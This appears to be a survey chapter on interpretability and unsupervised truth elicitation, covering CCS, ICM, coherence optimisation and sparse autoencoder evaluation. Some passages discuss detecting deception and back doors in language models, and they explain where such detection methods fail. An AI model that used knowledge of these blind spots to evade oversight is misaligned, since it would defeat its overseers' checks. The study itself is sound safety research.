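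Even among random-walk models, a better internal map does not guarantee better routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large model with two smaller ones that had been trained for longer. All three encoded the intersections about equally well, and position edits worked best in the large model. But the smaller models produced fewer illegal turns and completed about 78% of detours, against 63% for the large one. One of the smaller models came from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), where it was trained to predict its own next activations as well as the next turn. Its reconstructed map also looked more accurate, so in this comparison the same model did better on both the output check and the street probes.

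Internal evidence may also support several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, and found that several sets of units could reproduce a network's behaviour and several algorithms could match its activations. *Position* (2026) argues that it is hard to turn findings about mechanisms into descriptions of behaviour that hold in new settings. It recommends using behavioural tests to find a pattern and internal analysis to explain it. The taxi research followed roughly this order, since Beckmann and colleagues set out to explain failures that Vafa and colleagues had found. The accuracy of the model's internal map alone cannot show how often its routes reach their destination.

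### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

In the 17th century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very accurately. Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet,

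$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like this law.

Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, briefly retrains the model on a small amount of new data and examines how it fills in the rest, without reading its activations. In their simplest example, a marker moves left and right along a line of five positions. The researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position, show the model 100 sequences of moves, each labelled with the value of its final position, and ask it to label other sequences. A model that relies on position should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place and, over many random assignments, often give different labels to sequences that end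 in different places. On these two measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For the orbits, the new data depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine their motion in Newton's theory. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The team also retrained it to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, one of which, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

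This kind of test shows whether a model applies a law to a new task without being told to, so a model that fails may still have learned the law. The team gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models could no doubt have stated Newton's law if asked.

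Vafa and colleagues also found that models trained on the board game Othello tended to group together different boards that have the same legal moves. They take this as a sign that the models rely on something coarser than the board. The taxi model groups intersections in the same way, but it also distinguishes between them, and the grouping makes its position errors less harmful.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained model's token representations with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A model that represents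 positions this roughly cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

They then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers. When the model could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. The model that could use 100 positions made better predictions because its method was less sensitive to noise.

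A model can thus predict orbits well without Newton's law because it has learned another correct description. This is a plausible explanation of the original orbit model too, but Liu and colleagues' experiments do not establish it. Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses, whereas Liu and colleagues gave all their simulated suns the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined the pull of gravity. Their evidence also comes from probing the model's activations rather than changing them.

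Both teams acknowledge that they had to decide in advance what to look for. Liu and colleagues could search the activations for the dimensions of an ellipse because Kepler had already found that orbits are elliptical.

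## Searching a language model for truth without labels

The researchers who looked for a street map inside the taxi model had a real map to compare it with, but someone who asks a language model whether a long program contains a back door may have no way to check the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary training does not solve this problem. A model trained to imitate human text can learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to produce whatever the raters find convincing. Making the model more capable is unlikely to help, because the problem is the training objective.

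Predicting text well probably requires some information about what is true, since false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If that information is in the activations, a probe could read it. But an ordinary probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label questions they can't answer. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to find, without labels, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones.

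### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They feed both versions to the language model and record the activations at the last token. The two sets of activations differ partly because the final words differ, regardless of which answer is true. To remove this difference, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from the activations of each one. They do the same for the "No" versions.

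A probe then converts each version's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is this number for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two towards 0. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05, whereas two values of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, here 0.85, which counts as a "yes".

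Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The average excludes a sixth model because its training included nine of the ten datasets. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than by imitation of the mistakes.

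The method still used some labels. Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ on every question reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss cannot determine which answer means "yes". Burns and colleagues used the labels of each test set to pick the better of the two readings, though they describe a way to choose without labels in principle. They also used labels to balance the datasets so that both answers were equally common.

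### Why any yes-no property fits

The argument for CCS was that few properties other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of the questions is. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and let the probe give $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Substituting these values into the loss gives

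$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0 + 0 = 0.$$

The second term is zero because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0. No probe can have a lower loss, and this one answers each question with $h$.

Suppose $h$ is 1 for questions with an odd number of words. The probe then outputs "yes" for "Are cats mammals?" and "no" for "Is Paris in France?". Its loss is as low as that of a probe that gets both right.

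Imperfect probes have the same problem. If 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" but the consistency term is still 0.01. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula gives lower outputs a smaller penalty, for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by treating values near 0 and near 1 alike. With their correction, a probe's answers to any selection of questions can be reversed without changing the loss.

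This is a failure of identifiability, and Farquhar and colleagues compare it to Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentangled representations. But the proof shows only that such probes exist as functions. A real CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, so it can't track the number of words in a text unless something in the activations reflects that number. Which property it finds depends on what is easy to read from the activations, and that has to be determined by experiment.

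### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They appended the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the language model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods then scored 50% on the reviews' sentiment, which is no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. So did a substantial share of the 50 CCS runs, with perfect accuracy, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights. A probe trained with labels could still find the sentiment, so the information was still in the activations.

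Examples in real datasets don't end with "Banana", so the next experiment added something more natural, the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. After each review came "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then a question asking the model to judge the sentiment itself. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review.

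This does not prove that the model represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the two opinions in the prompt used the same word. Also, if everybody copies Alice, her opinion is a sensible prediction of what comes next. In any of these cases, the probe was not tracking the review, and nobody could have learned this from its loss.

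In a subtler version, Alice named the topics of short texts but always gave a wrong answer when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while PCA and k-means usually gave the right one. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less easily affected, and in the film review experiment Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was clear.

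Under normal conditions, CCS seems to get most of its accuracy from the paired texts rather than from the consistency term. Burns and colleagues also applied PCA to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, which ignores consistency, and got 70.1% right, against 71.2% for CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding further rules of logic would exclude distractions like "Banana", but they doubt that it would exclude other people's beliefs. A model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think, and these beliefs can be as consistent as true ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many such features, whereas Burns had suggested that there would be only a few, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one.

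### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. The method does not look at the model's activations.

They illustrate it with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Given the first three with the labels false, true and false, a language model should assign a high probability to "true" for the fourth. ICM computes this probability for every label in turn and adds up the logarithms:

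$$\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$. If each of the four labels has a probability of 0.9 given the others, the sum is -0.42. If the labels follow no pattern the model can pick up and each has a probability of 0.5, it is -2.77.

Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling both a claim and its reverse "true". Reversing all four labels would avoid contradictions too, but the model has learned from its training text what "true" and "harmless" mean, so the reversed labels get a lower score. Unlike CCS, ICM therefore doesn't need labels to tell "yes" from "no".

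Even twenty claims have over a million possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may or may not already have a label.
2. Give it the label that is most probable given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
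4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, keep the change only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

With the published settings, the search keeps 90% of changes that lower the score by 1 at the start and about 46% after a thousand steps. Keeping some of these changes lets it move away from bad early labels.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the finished labels and tested the models on new examples. The table gives the accuracy of these models and of CCS probes, in per cent. The "given labels" are the correct answers, except for helpful replies, where each label is one person's choice.

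| Task | ICM labels | Given labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this claim true or a misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

The researchers write that they were at first very skeptical of results so close to those from training on the real labels. They repeated the experiment with a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated it with separate code. The blog task is the closest to the original motive because people are bad at it (five annotators got only 60% right).

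Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked much better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, which suggests that ICM's success isn't simply due to language models tolerating wrong labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on four other datasets. On one of them, which asks how people in different countries would answer survey questions, average accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the correct ones. However, ICM's labels gave no significant gain over an unaided model for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell.

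Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a user who prefers poems that mention the sun, and gave the model pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connects good poems with the sun. Its labels may still have been coherent by some other standard of quality.

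In their largest experiment, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with those labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on an Anthropic blog, the same team reports that an assistant based on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

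The reward models, which score replies during this kind of training, show a similar difference. With 5,000 examples, ICM's labels did slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. This is awkward for a method meant for models stronger than people. Wen and colleagues reply that ICM can only bring out abilities a model already has, and they still expect it to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task.

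### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are. In these datasets, truth is often the most prominent property, the labels are balanced, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on them. They replaced ICM with a procedure that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels the examples based on its previous labels.

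One test paired a correct maths solution with an incorrect one. When the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2.

The researchers also tested a dataset in which they had not planted a distraction. It contained statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and they asked whether each was accurate. Except for ensembles that combined many PCA directions, every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This is more worrying than the "Banana" or Alice results, because a user could easily have a dataset like this one without noticing the problem.

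CCS has trouble with unbalanced data because of the averages it subtracts. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did get worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. However, they did as well as before, or better, when all the solutions were wrong, even though the same argument applies.

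Someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands will probably have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues imitated this by making 99% or 100% of the training examples harmless. They measured how often each method ranked a random harmless sequence of commands above a random malicious one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The only method to exceed 75% was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, instead of on the unbalanced data. It reached 87% with a Llama model of 70 billion weights, but only 67% with one of 8 billion.

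To test unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative opinions. A good method would score the opinions near the middle of the scale, since they have no correct label. But the opinion scores were spread out nearly as much as the maths scores, so a user could not have told from the scores which questions had an answer. The researchers concede that this mixture is not very realistic.

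They hoped that combining 128 or 256 probes would help, since at least some might track truth. As a form of weak supervision, they also added the labelled statements about numbers to the training of CCS. Both helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably.

### Does coherence lead to truth?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that it should. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM's score is closely related, but it uses the probability of each answer given all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

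A coherent set of answers takes few bits to write down, so a search for coherence favours simple patterns over arbitrary ones. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit, which holds with high probability, on the accuracy of a learner that has some correct labels and also prefers coherent answers. The limit is highest when the model that measures coherence is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available. On this view, internal coherence maximization (ICM) is not fully unsupervised, because the supervision comes from the text the model learned from.

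Qiu and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the worst case and that they have not compared coherence with other preferences in experiments. They offer their explanation of why coherence can work without an explicit set of correct labels as a conjecture.

One of their examples also shows that the most coherent answers can differ from the most accurate ones. Suppose 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest use mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. But 35% of people use mustard on burgers and 35% use ketchup on fries, so guessing mustard and ketchup for a stranger would get more individual answers right on average.

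A more common objection is that conspiracy theories can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most of them contradict the model's training data and so would score badly, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply is reasonable for claims that most written text contradicts, but weaker for misconceptions that are common in the text. It also doesn't help with the PolitiFact statements, because political leaning is a real property of those statements and pretraining seems to have made it more prominent than accuracy. The sun poems present the same difficulty, since a model's standard for good poetry can be sound and still differ from the user's.

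### Tests that still need labels

All the successes described here come from tasks for which researchers had labels, because they needed labels to measure accuracy. The evidence therefore comes from cases where an unsupervised method is least needed. Even the blog task, which was hard for people, had labels because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Some of the methods' settings also depended on labels. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose which end of a probe's scale meant "true" and the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. Qiu and colleagues used a coherence search to raise a small Llama model's accuracy on maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a user without the answers could not have known which round to stop at.

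The same team tested whether coherence can expose deception. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for convincing but wrong ones, and had a very small language model score them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when each solution was scored separately, but the honest ones scored higher when the score measured how much related solutions helped to predict each other. This is encouraging, but the researchers had requested the deception and knew which solutions were false. They say it is unclear whether the method would work on deception that arises naturally.

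Canavan and colleagues worry most about uses where no such test is possible, like looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method that had found the wrong property would still label every case, and its users might not discover the mistake until the method failed catastrophically.

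## Sparse autoencoders: reading a model with another unsupervised model

CCS searches a language model's activations for a single property, truth. A *sparse autoencoder* is supposed to list all the features that a layer represents, without anyone naming them in advance. It is a neural network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand.

If a layer stores its features in superposition, reading them requires knowing their directions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to try to find those directions.

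Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that researchers hoped a complete list of a model's features might let them check safety properties, such as that "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to assume that a network has one correct set of features and that a sparse autoencoder can find it. Training the autoencoder tests neither assumption, because it also uses no labels. A sparse autoencoder will produce a list of features from almost any activations, just as k-means will split even evenly spaced points into k groups, so somebody has to check whether the list means anything.

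### A few directions from a long list

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a sparse one has a middle layer longer than its input, but nearly all of that layer's activations must be zero for any one input. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 units. Their autoencoders had a *dictionary* of 73,728 directions, 32 for every unit, and used about 160 of them per token in the main comparison.

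Training works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the list of activations, $x$, at one layer for each token.
2. The encoder multiplies $x$ by its weights and replaces negative results with zero. This gives a strength $z_j$ for every direction $d_j$ in the dictionary.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$.
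4. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder's weights and the directions to lower the loss, averaged over all tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths. Researchers choose $\lambda$, and a larger value pushes more strengths to zero. They also keep every direction at length 1, because long directions with tiny strengths would otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token.

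The dictionary with the lowest loss may not match the features the network uses, as the earlier example of a two-unit layer that stores colours shows. Red was (1, 0), green was (-0.5, 0.87), and yellow, their sum, was (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with directions for red and green rebuilds yellow perfectly using each at a strength of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A dictionary with a separate direction for yellow needs only that direction at a strength of 1, so the penalty is 0.1. If yellow is common in the data, the loss therefore favours a yellow feature, even though the network built yellow out of red and green.

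### How features get their names

The directions in a trained dictionary have no names, and there are too many for people to read, so researchers have a language model describe them. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked GPT-4o mini for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o mini the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature, and had it predict which ones did. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would get about 0.5.

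This test needs no human labels because it checks the description against the feature's own activations. It therefore measures only how well the description fits the feature, and can't show whether the language model uses that feature.

A wrong description can also pass such a test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test texts would probably include neither, so the correct prediction would always be "inactive" and the description "Socrates" would get a perfect score. Korznikov and colleagues' balanced test would do better. If half of the 50 activating texts were about Los Angeles, the description would get those 25 wrong and score 0.75, which might still look acceptable.

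Yes-no tests also don't measure how strongly a feature responds. Zhang and Wang instead give the language model three texts with low, medium and high activation and ask it to rank them. They tried this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and an incorrect one that swapped medium and high. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-no tests did so for at most 22.

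### Recovering planted features

The most direct way to check a sparse autoencoder is to test it on activations whose features are already known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation list by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They set up the test to favor the autoencoders, for example by giving them the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

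In the more realistic setting, some features were active in 6% of the samples and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

Almost all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common, which helps explain why the reconstruction was so good. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. An autoencoder that learns these and approximates the rest can therefore reconstruct its input well while missing most of the features.

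The designs differed even more when all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's result shows that sparse autoencoders can work very well under favourable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions.

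*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that is more like language. Some of its 16,384 features form hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. The dictionaries had only 4,096 directions, on the assumption that real models also have more features than any dictionary can hold. The best dictionary design reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features it had matched. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

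Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to how well a design recovered features. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka recovered them best despite its poor reconstructions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance and recovered the features even less well.

Every feature in both experiments was a direction by construction, so these failures can't be explained the way defenders of sparse autoencoders sometimes explain disappointing results on language models, by saying that the models' features may not be simple directions. But nobody knows how closely the artificial frequencies and hierarchies resemble those in a real model, so the 7% to 9% is not an estimate for Gemma or any other language model.

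### Dictionaries with random parts

Since nobody has a list of a real model's features, Korznikov and colleagues turned to random baselines, much as Venet and colleagues had done with random sets of genes. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can change, but must stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
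- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and never change, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature.

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for full training. The table gives three other scores for BatchTopK. The probing test picks the one feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy. The editing test replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the language model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French.

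| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, which is probably why even the frozen versions do well at probing.

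However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this limit still allows a lot of learning. The researchers also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the scores do not depend much on how far the directions can move.

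The versions with fully frozen parts are cleaner controls, and they did worse. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Fully trained autoencoders also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but the usual scores exaggerate how much. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the method.

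TopK's success with planted features did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK came about as close to full training as frozen versions of the other designs.

### Another seed, another dictionary

If a network has one correct set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should both find it. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the two sets of features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

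Dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features per dictionary, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the first autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt the feature. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide the activations rather than as a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

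The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October 2026, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature. For Gemma-2-2B, the percentages were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Standard design with sparsity penalty |
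|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would have had a dictionary in which most features were still changing. More data clearly help, but Ghosh and colleagues' proof that dictionaries eventually agree assumes the features are identifiable, and more data cannot make them identifiable.

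### Are the unstable features important?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and only about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller (16,384 features), and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

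The unstable features also contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable ones still worsened the predictions much less. The descriptions of unstable features were more often about spelling or punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

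Features may often be unstable because two runs can represent the same plane with differently rotated pairs of directions, as in the example of the balls. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. They acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises in the same way.

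The unstable share fell with further training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Whether that is acceptable depends on what researchers want to find. A safety researcher might be looking for a feature that indicates deception, even though such a feature might be active on very few tokens and contribute almost nothing to the average prediction.

Checking whether a dictionary's features are stable across a second seed detects one problem that descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the descriptions could still score highly, but most of the stable features disappeared. However, a feature can be stable, as a cluster can, without the network using it.

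The design with a sparsity penalty was the most stable, with under 1% of its features unstable. But it was less accurate, explaining 83% to 86% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

### Two proposals for what a feature should be

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have had no agreed definition of a good set of features. Two papers from October 2026 propose testable definitions.

Zhang and Wang base their requirements for features on what people need in an explanation. Each feature should stand for one concept, and no two features should stand for the same one. Together the features should cover all the concepts, none should go unused, and only a few should be active at once. Researchers can check all of this directly when they plant the features, but in a language model they have to rely on substitutes such as description scores, because nobody has a complete list of concepts.

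They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and looked closely at the quarter of features with the largest average share of the total activation. Most tests give all features equal weight, so they can miss problems in the few that matter most. On the ordering test, this quarter scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was not statistically significant in two of the seven designs. Duplication was a clearer problem. In the typical autoencoder, a feature in this quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

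In one autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to words such as "their" and "whose". The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times, so they looked like separate features. Yet their directions were similar, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely in most prompts. Describing the features only by the texts that activate them would miss these similarities.

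Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every list of activations is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$ "atomic" features. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, any dictionary that describes every list exactly must allow at least $K$ directions per list, and at least $2K$ if the dictionary has fewer than $M$ directions in total.

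They illustrate the pressure towards shared features with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk. That would take "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no better than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". Similarly, a yellow feature is efficient only while red and green nearly always occur together.

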